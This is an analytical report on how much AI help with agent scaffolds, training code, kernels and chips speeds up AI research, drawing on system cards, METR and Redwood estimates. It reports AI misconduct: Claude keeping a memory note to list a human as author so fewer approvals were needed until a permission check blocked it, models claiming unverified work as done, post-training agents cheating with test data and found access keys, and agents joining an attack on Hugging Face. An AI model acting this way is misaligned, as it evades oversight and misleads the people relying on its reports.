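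The archive and the self-editing both contributed to the gains. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the edits, instead of letting improved agents make them, the gains soon tapered off. The full system also beat a version that had no archive and always built on the latest agent, because one bad edit could hold back the rest of that version's run.

People still design good agents too. On SWE-bench, the system's best agent was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent whose score the benchmark's team had reproduced, but it fell short of the best commercial agents. On Polyglot, the system's best agent far surpassed Aider, whose developer had been refining it against that benchmark for over a year. That comparison may favor their system, because Zhang and colleagues counted only first attempts, while Aider's public leaderboard allows a second attempt after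 the agent sees the test results. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model use.

The winning score in a search like this tends to be too high, because the search picks the highest of many noisy scores. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14 percent on both, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, guard against this by choosing agents on one set of tasks and reporting scores on another. In twelve runs with GPT-4o, their method of deciding which edits to pursue reached 87.0 percent on unseen programming problems, a modest gain over the 84.2 percent reached by a simpler version of the method.

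The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements carried over better in one direction than the other. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that had evolved there. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 30 for the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench. SWE-bench tasks can involve changes to several files in a large project, while a Polyglot task mostly means writing one file from scratch. An agent that has learned to handle the larger job can apparently do the smaller one, but the reverse doesn't hold. The experiments on the two benchmarks also used different models, which may explain part of the gap.

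The improvements carried over well to a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0 percent on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5 percent. The original agent, which used a simple scaffold, scored no higher than it had with the older model.

A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, goes further by judging an agent partly by how well its descendants do, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The Mendel Gödel Machine of Liu and colleagues builds on that design and gives the agent more evidence for each edit. Earlier systems showed the agent a record of one failure, which might have been an accident. This one can also show it several of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. A defect that appears in two failures is more likely to be real, and another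 agent's success shows what the failed attempt was missing.

This method raised the score of the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Polyglot from 50.8 to 93.3 percent. That is higher than the published score of GPT-5, which by outside estimates has about 117 times as many parameters. When Liu and colleagues used the finished scaffold with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that model scored 96.9 percent.

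This is the strongest evidence that a scaffold can substitute for a bigger model, at least on one benchmark. It resembles the 2023 compute estimates, but it is hard to convert into an amount of training compute. GPT-5's score came from a public leaderboard, so it didn't have a scaffold evolved on those exercises. Such a scaffold would probably close much of the gap.

Capable models increasingly do some of this work unprompted. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program to predict patrols' movements. The survey describes Live-SWE-agent, which extends its own tools while it works on a bug. As this becomes normal, advice on building better tools will add less to what the developer's model would have built anyway.

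### Memory

The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much an agent can gain from remembering its earlier thinking within one run. Agent memory lets it keep that thinking across sessions, over days or weeks. In the self-editing systems, the archive of old agents and test logs serves the same purpose, and Liu and colleagues got their gains by using it better.

Notes help only if the agent consults them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes an agent that checked its notes too late. An employee had asked it to improve a website. It built a screenshot tool that risked taking over the employee's browser during a video meeting, and went ahead even after noticing the meeting. It checked its memory only later, and found the employee's preferred tool and a method that had already worked on the same project.

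Memory can also preserve a bad habit. Anthropic requires two people to approve code changes written by an agent, but only one if a person wrote them. In one session, Claude saved a note to itself to list the human user as the author of its changes, because this reduced the number of approvals needed. When the user later asked for help getting an urgent change accepted, Claude read the note, planned to put the user's name on the agent's work, and worked out that the user could then approve the change alone. A permission check blocked the attempt.

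Without the note, the workaround might have ended with the session in which Claude thought of it. The note turned it into a standing instruction, and it came up again just when the user was in a hurry. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, Anthropic counts this case among 9, about 1 percent, in which Claude worked around a block instead of stopping. That rate is high for an agent that handles hundreds of tasks a week.

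The form of the memory affects the risk. Claude's note was ordinary text, so a person who read the file could have found the instruction and deleted it. Even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that OpenAI's models retain between moves in ARC-AGI-3. A developer who wants an agent to remember more can keep the notes readable, separate facts about the project from instructions to the agent, and put permission checks where the notes cannot change them. A model that helps with memory can suggest all of this without adding much work for the developer.

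### Orchestration

Anthropic's system card also contains one of the more detailed public comparisons of single agents with teams, all running Claude Mythos 5. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, a single agent with a limit of 10 million tokens scored 88.0 percent. A team of ten agents that could message one another scored 4.2 points higher and finished 2.7 times as fast. The highest score, 93.3 percent, came from a lead agent that gave work to long-lived assistants and kept working in the meantime. When the lead agent had to wait for all its assistants to finish, the system was slower and used more tokens.

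Most of the time saved came from the hard questions. On questions that earlier Claude models had usually answered correctly, the ten-agent team was typically slightly slower than one agent, because the agents spent time coordinating. On the harder ones, the team was typically 1.6 times as fast, and its total time fell by a factor of 4.4. Five agents worked about as fast as ten. Anthropic calculated these times from the amount of text processed and the time taken by tools, so they leave out delays such as waiting for a free server.

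On ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code, a team of five scored 7.9 points more than one agent and took less than a third of the time to reach a 60 percent pass rate on the hidden tests. But each agent had its own limit of a million tokens, so the team could use five times as many as the single agent, which may account for some of the extra points. The ten-agent BrowseComp team had the same total limit as the single agent it was compared with, so its gain is harder to attribute to a higher limit, although larger teams did use more text.

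Bobadilla-Suarez and Suh argue that choosing the best of several agents' answers can reach the best single agent's ceiling sooner but can't raise it. Anthropic's teams of agents scored above the best single agent, but they divided the work, exchanged findings and shared code rather than simply voting on finished answers. Each agent could also give its whole working memory to one part of the problem. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that a request to run an agent five times and keep the best answer deserves less attention than a request to coordinate five agents on a long project.

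For AI research, the time saved may matter more than the extra points. If a team finishes a day's engineering in a third of the time, the researcher can start the next experiment the same afternoon, provided there are chips to run it on. Anyone with enough money for tokens can buy this speed, and most of the designs are public. Help with orchestration is most useful to people who already have long research projects that can be split up, and the budget to run many agents on them.

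Orchestration also makes an agent's work harder to check. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude was investigating errors after a software release and had sent out assistants to gather facts. One assistant reported an alert, and Claude told the user it was part of the incident. When the user questioned this, Claude saw that the alert had gone off before the release, so the release could not have caused it. A person supervising one agent might catch such a mistake at its source, but here a second agent had already repeated the claim with confidence. Ten agents also produce more for a supervisor to read.

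Agents may also coordinate in ways that their developer never planned. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents joined in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The attack later prompted OpenAI to build the test of overreach described in its *GPT-6 Astra*. Logged messages, separate credentials and a limit on how many agents a lead agent can start make such behaviour easier to catch or contain. These safeguards matter as much for agents that process refunds as for those that work in a research laboratory.

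### Features that bring such work closer to the line

Most help with tools, notes or teams of agents gives a developer one improvement, and the developer decides what to do next. The work moves closer to the line when the agent edits its own successors and these are selected by score. That loop can keep producing improvements after the help ends. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better when improved agents made the edits, which is recursive self-improvement on a small scale.

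People still wrote that system's rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, have brought gains in more than one domain, and they let the agent rewrite the improvement procedure too. Each such step removes a decision that a person used to make.

It is unclear how far a closed loop can improve an agent whose weights are fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez and Suh expect diminishing returns as long as the agent can only choose from the same set of changes. They suggest that it could escape them by rewriting its tools, its tests and the way it breaks up tasks, which would make new changes possible. On a public coding benchmark, they found that the gain from each extra round of revision shrank towards zero, although the remaining tasks were also fewer and harder. The published loops have shown no runaway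 improvement, but this is limited evidence because they have run for weeks on narrow benchmarks.

A closed loop is not enough to make a request worrying. If the accounting company let its agent propose changes to its own prompts and tools, test each version on last year's bugs, and keep the best, the company would end up with a better bug fixer.

The same loop matters much more if the score measures success at research, such as proposing experiments, running them and drawing the right conclusions. It matters most if the score measures how well the agent improves the training of other models, because the loop could then lead to new weights as well as a new scaffold. Zhang and colleagues mention an agent that rewrites its own training script as a future step, which they left out because of the computing it would need. An agent built to fix bugs can also work on training code, but gains on one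 kind of task may not carry over to another. The Polyglot agent gained little on SWE-bench, even though both involve programming. Someone who wants a good research agent will therefore probably have to test it on research, and those tests are often visible in the code or the request.

It also matters whether the gains survive a change of model. Anthropic's context resets stopped being useful when Opus 4.5 arrived, so they could not add to the next generation's progress. The scaffold from the Darwin Gödel Machine added 40 points with a newer model, and the one from the Mendel Gödel Machine worked with a model from another developer. When gains last, each new model starts from a better scaffold, and improvements to models and scaffolds accumulate. A developer can check for this by running the old and new scaffolds with two different models. Without a test, the best clue is what the change does.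 A general method for comparing several attempts is likely to last, while a workaround for one model's quirks is not.

Plenty of harmless work has this durability, including the tool that lets an agent edit one line at a time. The case for caution is strongest when all of these features occur together, as in a request to build an agent that rewrites its own code, keeps the versions that train the best small model, and carries its improvements over to each new model. Even then, the help may add little if the developer only wants to reproduce a published system, because the code for both the Darwin and the Mendel Gödel Machine is public. It adds more if the developer wants an unpublished search method and has the chips to apply the results to a large model.

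## Judging help with training code, computing infrastructure and chips

Of all the help developers ask for, help with training code comes closest to dangerously speeding up AI self-improvement, because it can improve the model itself and every product that runs on it. Help with computing infrastructure for training or with chip design can also improve the model, but less directly.

However, most training code has nothing to do with frontier models. Work in this area ranges from fine-tuning a model in an afternoon to designing new chips, and the value of getting a result faster varies greatly.

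### Fine-tuning and post-training

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a small set of examples. Companies, university groups and hobbyists do this on one or a few chips, usually starting from an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Finishing the accounting company's fine-tuning run an hour sooner would save the company a few dollars and wouldn't change anyone else's model.

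Post-training is a bigger job that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions and uses tools. Developers often start by training the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

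*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do post-training alone. Each agent got a small base model, a benchmark on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a common data-centre chip. The agent had to find its own data and write its own code.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a base model to write short programs. The first attempt used 203,000 examples and timed out, so the agent cut the set to 20,000 and trained again. The new model wouldn't load, and the agent worked out that a file was missing and downloaded it. After a final round with 30,000 examples, the model solved 37 percent of the test problems, up from zero. The run took a little over nine hours, and the Opus 4.5 usage cost less than five dollars.

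Across four base models and seven benchmarks, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 percent. The developers' own post-trained versions of these models averaged 51.1 percent. Much of the agent's gain probably came from teaching the models how to lay out an answer, because the base models reached 18.1 percent without further training when the prompt included a few worked examples.

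Agents did better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to score 89 percent on a test of function calling, which requires the model to produce a correctly formatted command. Google's own version scored 67 percent, but Google had trained it to do many things, while the agent could focus on this one test.

The gap has since narrowed. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9 percent for the best agent. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports 36.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on one small base model, compared with 44.8 percent for the developer's version. The agent scored higher on function calling (93.5 to 84.0) but much lower on creative writing (13.6 to 49.2).

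*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 runs and found that agents reliably carry out the strategy they have chosen, and that execution is not the main constraint. One example suggests that agents have more trouble recognizing when to change strategy. Claude Code raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 10 to 65 percent within four hours, then kept adjusting the learning rate, resampling the data and training for longer, when an expert might have tried a different approach.

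Rank and colleagues also caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions, downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Anyone who hands this work to an agent needs to check for the same behavior, because cheating can give a useless model an excellent score.

These results suggest that help with small-scale post-training is fairly safe to give. An engineer who wants a small model with better function calling can have an agent train one overnight for a few tens of dollars. Agents from several developers can do this. In the *TrainExplorer* comparison, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8, so a refusal from one of them would achieve little.

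Helping develop a new reinforcement learning method that works on a frontier model is much closer to the line. Few people know such methods, and using one would produce a stronger general-purpose model. But a blanket rule against such help would also hinder safety work, because post-training is one of the main ways developers make models safer.

### Faster kernels

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two large grids of numbers. Training repeats these operations constantly, so specialists at chip makers and AI labs work hard to speed them up. A student with one rented chip can also write kernels.

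Anthropic tests how much a model can speed up a slow kernel. Claude Mythos 5's best result on the hard version was 430.93 times the original speed, and Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about forty hours to reach 300 times. A more practical result comes second-hand from Data Science Dojo, a training company, which writes that Anthropic reported a 2.5-fold speed-up when Claude Fable 5.1 optimised kernels for deep-learning models. The starting points probably explain most of the difference, since a kernel can become 430 times as fast only if it was very slow to begin with.

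Gains are smaller still on code that experts have already tuned. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the models then build on the best versions. AlphaEvolve produced a 23 percent speedup in a kernel used to train Gemini, which cut total training time by 1 percent.

Those two figures show why making a kernel much faster can shorten training only slightly. If a kernel takes up a share f of the training time, making it s times as fast saves f × (1 − 1/s) of the total. With s = 1.23 and a saving of 1 percent, f is about 5 percent, so even a 430-fold speed-up of that kernel would have saved only about 5 percent of the training time.

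Google got the 1 percent gain after days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. Though small, both gains are worth a lot at Google's scale, but they would make little difference to a company renting four chips.

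### Pretraining, large clusters and chip design

A pretraining pipeline collects text, removes duplicates and junk, sets how much of each kind of text to include, and feeds the result to the chips. University groups build small pipelines for study, but only a few well-funded organisations run them near the frontier.

Rank and colleagues put H100 rental at $2.50 to $3 an hour. At that price, renting 10,000 of them for 90 days would cost between $54 million and $65 million. A method that reached the same result 10 percent sooner would save nine days and about $6 million. An improvement in the data could be worth even more, because it makes the finished model better as well as cheaper.

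Making thousands of chips work together is a skill of its own. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so the training code splits the model and its training text across many, and the chips have to exchange results at every step. One broken chip can stop all the others. Meta reported in 2024 that it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, roughly one every three hours. The chips also ran at only about 40 percent of their theoretical speed. Raising that to 50 percent would have helped as much as adding 4,000 chips.

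Help with these problems is the strongest candidate for restriction, because it mainly benefits organisations with many chips but limited expertise, and few people without a large cluster have a practical use for the details. Exceptions include students preparing for job interviews and academics who simulate large clusters on small ones.

Chip design has the widest effects and the longest delay. A better chip speeds up all the training done on it, but typically takes years to design and manufacture. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Google, design the chips used for frontier training. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing some unnecessary bits from a Google circuit for multiplying matrices. Google included the change in a forthcoming chip after its designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly. The delay makes help with chip design less urgent to restrict than help with a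 training run that starts next week, though the eventual effect could be larger.

### The tests that models outgrew

Tests used to show that AI was too weak to add much to this work. In 2024, METR tested AI agents and human experts on RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven research-engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published results from the original code and data, success rates rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to near-perfect fifteen months later, according to Anthropic.

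Anthropic used its own set of research tasks as rule-out evaluations. If a model failed them, Anthropic could be confident that it lacked skills it would probably need to speed up AI research much. Passing showed little, because the tasks cover only part of what researchers do. Mythos 5 now passes all but one of the tasks.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Estimated human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 430.93× | 300× takes 40 hours |
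| Speed up the training of a small language model | 69.61× | 4× takes 4 to 8 hours |
| Forecast a time series (lower error is better) | 4.51 | 5.3 takes 40 hours |
| Train a virtual four-legged robot | 29.54 | 12 takes 4 hours |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 85.3% of the complex tests | 90% takes 40 hours |

The language-model task, Anthropic's standard exercise for each new model, has the longest public record. The score for each attempt is the original training time divided by the fastest training time achieved with code that still passes every correctness test. A score of 69.61 means that training that originally took 70 minutes now takes about one minute. Anthropic averages the score over roughly thirty attempts.

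In 2026, Anthropic discovered that a bug had affected all its past results on the evaluation. Training time depended partly on the computer's main processor, and the evaluation had run on whichever type was available. Anthropic repeated the evaluation in June, using one type of processor for every run.

| Model | Published speed-up | Speed-up in the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99× | 3.95× |
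| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 32.64× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | 69.61× |

The re-run didn't change the general trend, but it did change the newest model's apparent gain. If Anthropic had compared Mythos 5 with the old figure for Mythos Preview, it would have found a gain of 64 percent. On equal hardware, the gain was 14 percent. An error like this could make ordinary progress look like a sudden acceleration, or hide a real acceleration.

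Opus 4.8 scored well below its predecessor, Opus 4.7, for a different reason. After its first improvements, it typically did one more round of optimisation, judged the result good enough and stopped. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so it seems to have the ability but use it less consistently.

A model that stops early can fail a task it could have completed. This is a problem for a rule-out evaluation, which treats failure as evidence that a model lacks an ability. A customer could get around the early stopping by telling the model to keep going, so evaluators would have to do the same before they could trust a low score.

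In practice, the opposite problem made the tests useless. METR had already pointed out, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that models had saturated most of the company's autonomy evaluations, scoring too high for the tests to reveal much. By June, the compiler task was the only one that models hadn't saturated, and Mythos 5 missed that task's threshold by less than five points. Anthropic therefore stopped relying on the results, and it didn't run the tests for Mythos 5.1, released in September.

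The tests are still useful for judging requests for help, even though they no longer show whether a model could replace a research team. They show that a model can make training code run much faster when someone gives it a clear measure of success, which a customer with expert staff can supply.

### What the models still do badly

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below its threshold mainly because of how the model performed in everyday work. It used Claude to look for problems in its sample of 886 everyday uses. In the largest group it describes, 41 cases or about 5 percent, the model stated guesses as facts. In another 16, the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't.

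One of the 41 involved the software release in which Claude wrongly counted an earlier alert as part of the incident. While monitoring the release, Claude reported no sign of errors, but it had searched for only one kind, and 77,000 errors of another kind were accumulating. When it later investigated the incident, it underestimated the number of errors by a factor of 20. In another case, Claude told a user it had verified a revenue report from end to end, but it had never run the report, which failed as soon as the user tried it.

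Such mistakes matter more in research than in the speed tests. Someone who makes training code faster finds out within minutes whether the change worked, but a researcher who accepts a false claim about an experiment may spend weeks building on it. The reviewed uses were not mostly failures, though. Anthropic also looked at sessions of about average value. In one, Claude built the tools for an interpretability experiment, ran it and reported the results with few problems.

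Before Mythos 5 was released, METR tested an early version on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave too much weight to the wrong information.

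METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". These tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities by themselves, so METR also relied on the general trend in capabilities and some further evidence from Anthropic.

METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September, found that the model did particularly well on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, but remained below expert level on two other tests, one of open-ended research and one of conceptual argument. METR thought the model's training might have included tasks similar to the speedrun. It suspects that much of AI research resembles the other two tests more than the speedrun, because feedback is scarcer and takes more resources to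 get, and researchers have to rely on judgement.

Models' judgement shows signs of improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. The gain between models is more meaningful than either score, because both models faced the same moments. The scores don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

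Anthropic has replaced its old tests with CoBench, which uses problems that its engineers have already solved. The model gets the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages as they stood on a past date, and has to find the cause of a fault. Anthropic expects that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was a little more useful for this kind of work. It may have scored lower than Opus 5 because it ended its investigations sooner, much as Opus 4.8 had stopped optimising early.

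CoBench is closer to real work than the old tasks, but it covers only part of a researcher's job. Researchers also have to decide what to investigate, and Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks mostly neglect the choice of ideas. If a model passes CoBench next year with a score of 90 percent, Anthropic will again have little idea what the pass means.

Whether the model can do research alone matters less in judging a customer's request, because a company with good researchers can choose the experiments and check the results itself, and use the model for the code. The weaknesses that keep Mythos 5.1 below Anthropic's threshold would reduce the value of its help most for people without such researchers.

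### Whether chips are the real limit

One could object that none of this help matters much without chips. An explanation of how to train across thousands of chips is valuable to a laboratory that has them but harmless when given to a student who doesn't. On this view, governments and companies should control the chips and let models answer freely.

A 10 percent saving on computing is worth about $3 to a student who trains for ten hours on one H100, and about $6 million to a developer that uses ten thousand of them for ninety days. The student often can't find out whether a large-scale method works. Anthropic had this problem in its project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Its agents used about $18,000 of computing and closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best achievable ones, while two human researchers had closed about 23 percent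 in a week. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

The answers still matter when chips are limited, because better methods get more out of each chip. If a method halves the computing needed for a near-frontier model, an organisation with five thousand chips can train a model that used to take ten thousand. Controls on chips then have to cover more organisations to have the same effect.

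A shortage of chips can also make help with training code more valuable than other coding help. Suppose an experiment takes one day to write and four days to run. If AI writes the code instantly, the experiment takes four days instead of five, a speed-up of 1.25. If AI instead makes the training code run twice as fast, the experiment takes three days, a speed-up of 1.67. If a laboratory already has finished code waiting for available chips, it can't run more experiments by writing code sooner, but it can run twice as many if the code runs twice as fast.

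In this example, the chip shortage reduces the effect of faster coding but not of more efficient training. Anthropic makes the related argument that large-scale research progress depends mostly on how many experiments a developer can run, and how quickly.

It is also hard to tell who has access to chips. At the prices Rank and colleagues give, renting a thousand H100s would cost about $2 million a month, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A student who learns an unpublished method can post it online, where a laboratory may find it.

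The argument from chips therefore supports a narrow restriction better than no restriction. It gives good reason to help freely with fine-tuning and other work on a few chips, and to be careful with methods that are useful only on thousands. Requests involving such methods often reveal their scale, for example through a configuration file for 4,000 chips or a log of failures across a data centre. Kernels are harder to judge because most run on one chip at a time, so a student renting one H100 and a laboratory with ten thousand can use identical code.

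## Measuring whether AI help speeds up AI research as a whole

A laboratory can't measure the pace of its research as precisely as it can time a faster kernel. That pace matters most for drawing the line, because help with training code is dangerous only if it brings stronger models noticeably sooner. Published estimates of the effect range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, largely because people measure different things. Some measure how fast developers write code. Others estimate the researcher speed-up, which covers everything a researcher does, or the progress acceleration, which is how much faster the models improve.

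### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half reading, planning experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. An AI model then makes the coding eight times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The same work now takes 22.5 hours, 2.5 for the code and 20 for everything else, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast:

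1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed, because the other 20 hours would remain.

The researcher will keep working, though, and can spend the spare 17.5 hours on more research. Some of that time will go into code that used to be too much trouble to write. How much this adds depends on how well extra code can replace other work. Economists often model such cases with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If coding and other work matter equally, research output is √(code × other work). The researcher then does best by still coding for half the week, which yields eight times as much code and the same amount of other work. Research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The lower figure of 1.8 is right if every experiment needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so that extra code is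 useless on its own.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that research on better algorithms speeds up by a factor of L^0.55 × C^0.45. L is how many times as fast researchers work, and C is the laboratory's computing power for experiments divided by what it would otherwise have. If both double, research goes twice as fast. If researchers work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes only about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55).

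Redwood attributes only about two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and the other third to larger training runs, which don't happen sooner when researchers work faster. A fourfold researcher speed-up therefore makes progress 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75, times as fast. By the same formula, the researcher whose eightfold gain in coding made them 1.8 times as fast overall makes progress only about 1.25 times as fast.

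The exponents are guesses. Redwood thinks the one for labour could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and across that range a fourfold speed-up accelerates progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, faster researchers would not speed up algorithmic progress, because the chips would still run the same number of experiments. In practice researchers can adapt somewhat, by dropping weak ideas before testing them or making the test code run faster.

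Measuring only AI's contribution can understate how much AI research has sped up, because a laboratory's computing power usually grows too. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives an example in which computing power rises eightfold over two years and researchers become about 3.5 times as fast. Research on algorithms would then go about five times as fast, but AI would account for only a doubling.

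### Trials and surveys of developers

The most direct way to measure whether AI speeds up coding is a randomised trial. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work through issues in their own projects and chose at random which issues they could use AI on. The developers took 19 percent longer on the issues where AI was allowed. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

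The slowdown result is out of date because the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. But the misjudgement of about 40 percentage points still matters, because much of the later evidence comes from people's estimates of their own speed.

When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to decline, which would make the measured gain too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

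Refusing to work without AI doesn't prove a large gain either. The developers in the first trial thought AI was helping them, so they would have had reason to refuse.

Faster coding also doesn't necessarily lead to much more finished software. If a team writes three times as much code with AI but still decides what to build, tests it and fixes what breaks at the old pace, it will probably release far less than three times as much software. AI research has similar stages, and researchers also have to wait for chips.

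Between February and April 2026, METR also asked technical workers to estimate their own gains from AI, and got usable answers from 349 of them, including engineers, academics and founders. The survey distinguished speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, from value, meaning how much more useful work a person gets done. The two differ when people take on tasks only because AI makes them quick. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes instead of two days, but this adds little value if the project barely needed one.

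The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on how METR worded the value question. The value figures are closer to a researcher speed-up, but even they may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

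### Anthropic's survey and its merged code

Anthropic has asked its own staff a similar question. About 130 people answered a Slack poll in March 2026, and the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold. The company said it took the result seriously. Redwood objects that Anthropic never made clear what the number measured. A fourfold gain could mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI is as useful as hiring three more people for every employee, or as letting every employee think, write and attend meetings at four times the speed. Only the last is a fourfold researcher speed-up in the sense used in Redwood's formula, and it is by far the most demanding.

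METR had already criticised an Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, objecting to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated R&D, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR noted in the updated version of the review that the report also relied heavily on internal material that outsiders could not see.

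Merged code can be counted without relying on engineers' opinions of their own productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies. The rise is in the amount of code written, whereas the researcher in the worked example coded eight times as fast. If research needed code and thought in fixed proportions, a researcher who spent half the week coding could at most double the amount of code they wrote, however fast the AI. An eightfold rise therefore shows that people are writing a lot of code they would not have written before.

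With that constraint, Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time away from coding, so the amount of code can rise eightfold only if AI makes each hour of coding at least 23 times as productive, and the researcher speed-up is 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, researchers code nearly all the time, a fourfold gain per hour is enough, and the speed-up is 3.07. Both results are close to the simple answer of √8, or about 2.83. Kwa then allows for AI speeding up routine code more than critical code, which lowers the range to between 2.3 and 2.7.

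AI may use more lines to do the same job, which would make line counts overstate the speed-up. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is inflated by a factor in the middle of that range, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the researcher speed-up falls to around 2. Some of the code may also be nearly worthless. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who redid a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa estimates a speed-up of about 2.5, counting only help with code, and notes that others at METR disagree.

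Redwood's estimate for April was much lower, about 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering. Redwood had low confidence in these figures but believed that well-informed Anthropic employees thought the answer was closer to 1.5 than to 4. The estimates are closer together after Redwood's formula converts them to progress. The table also includes informal Slack polls from October, in which staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

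| Estimate at Anthropic | Researcher speed-up | Progress acceleration | With labour's exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, April 2026 | 1.55× | 1.2× | 1.1–1.2× |
| Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5× | 1.4× | 1.2–1.6× |
| Staff survey, March 2026 | 4× | 1.8× | 1.3–2.1× |
| Staff polls, October 2026 | 12× | 2.9× | 1.7–4.1× |

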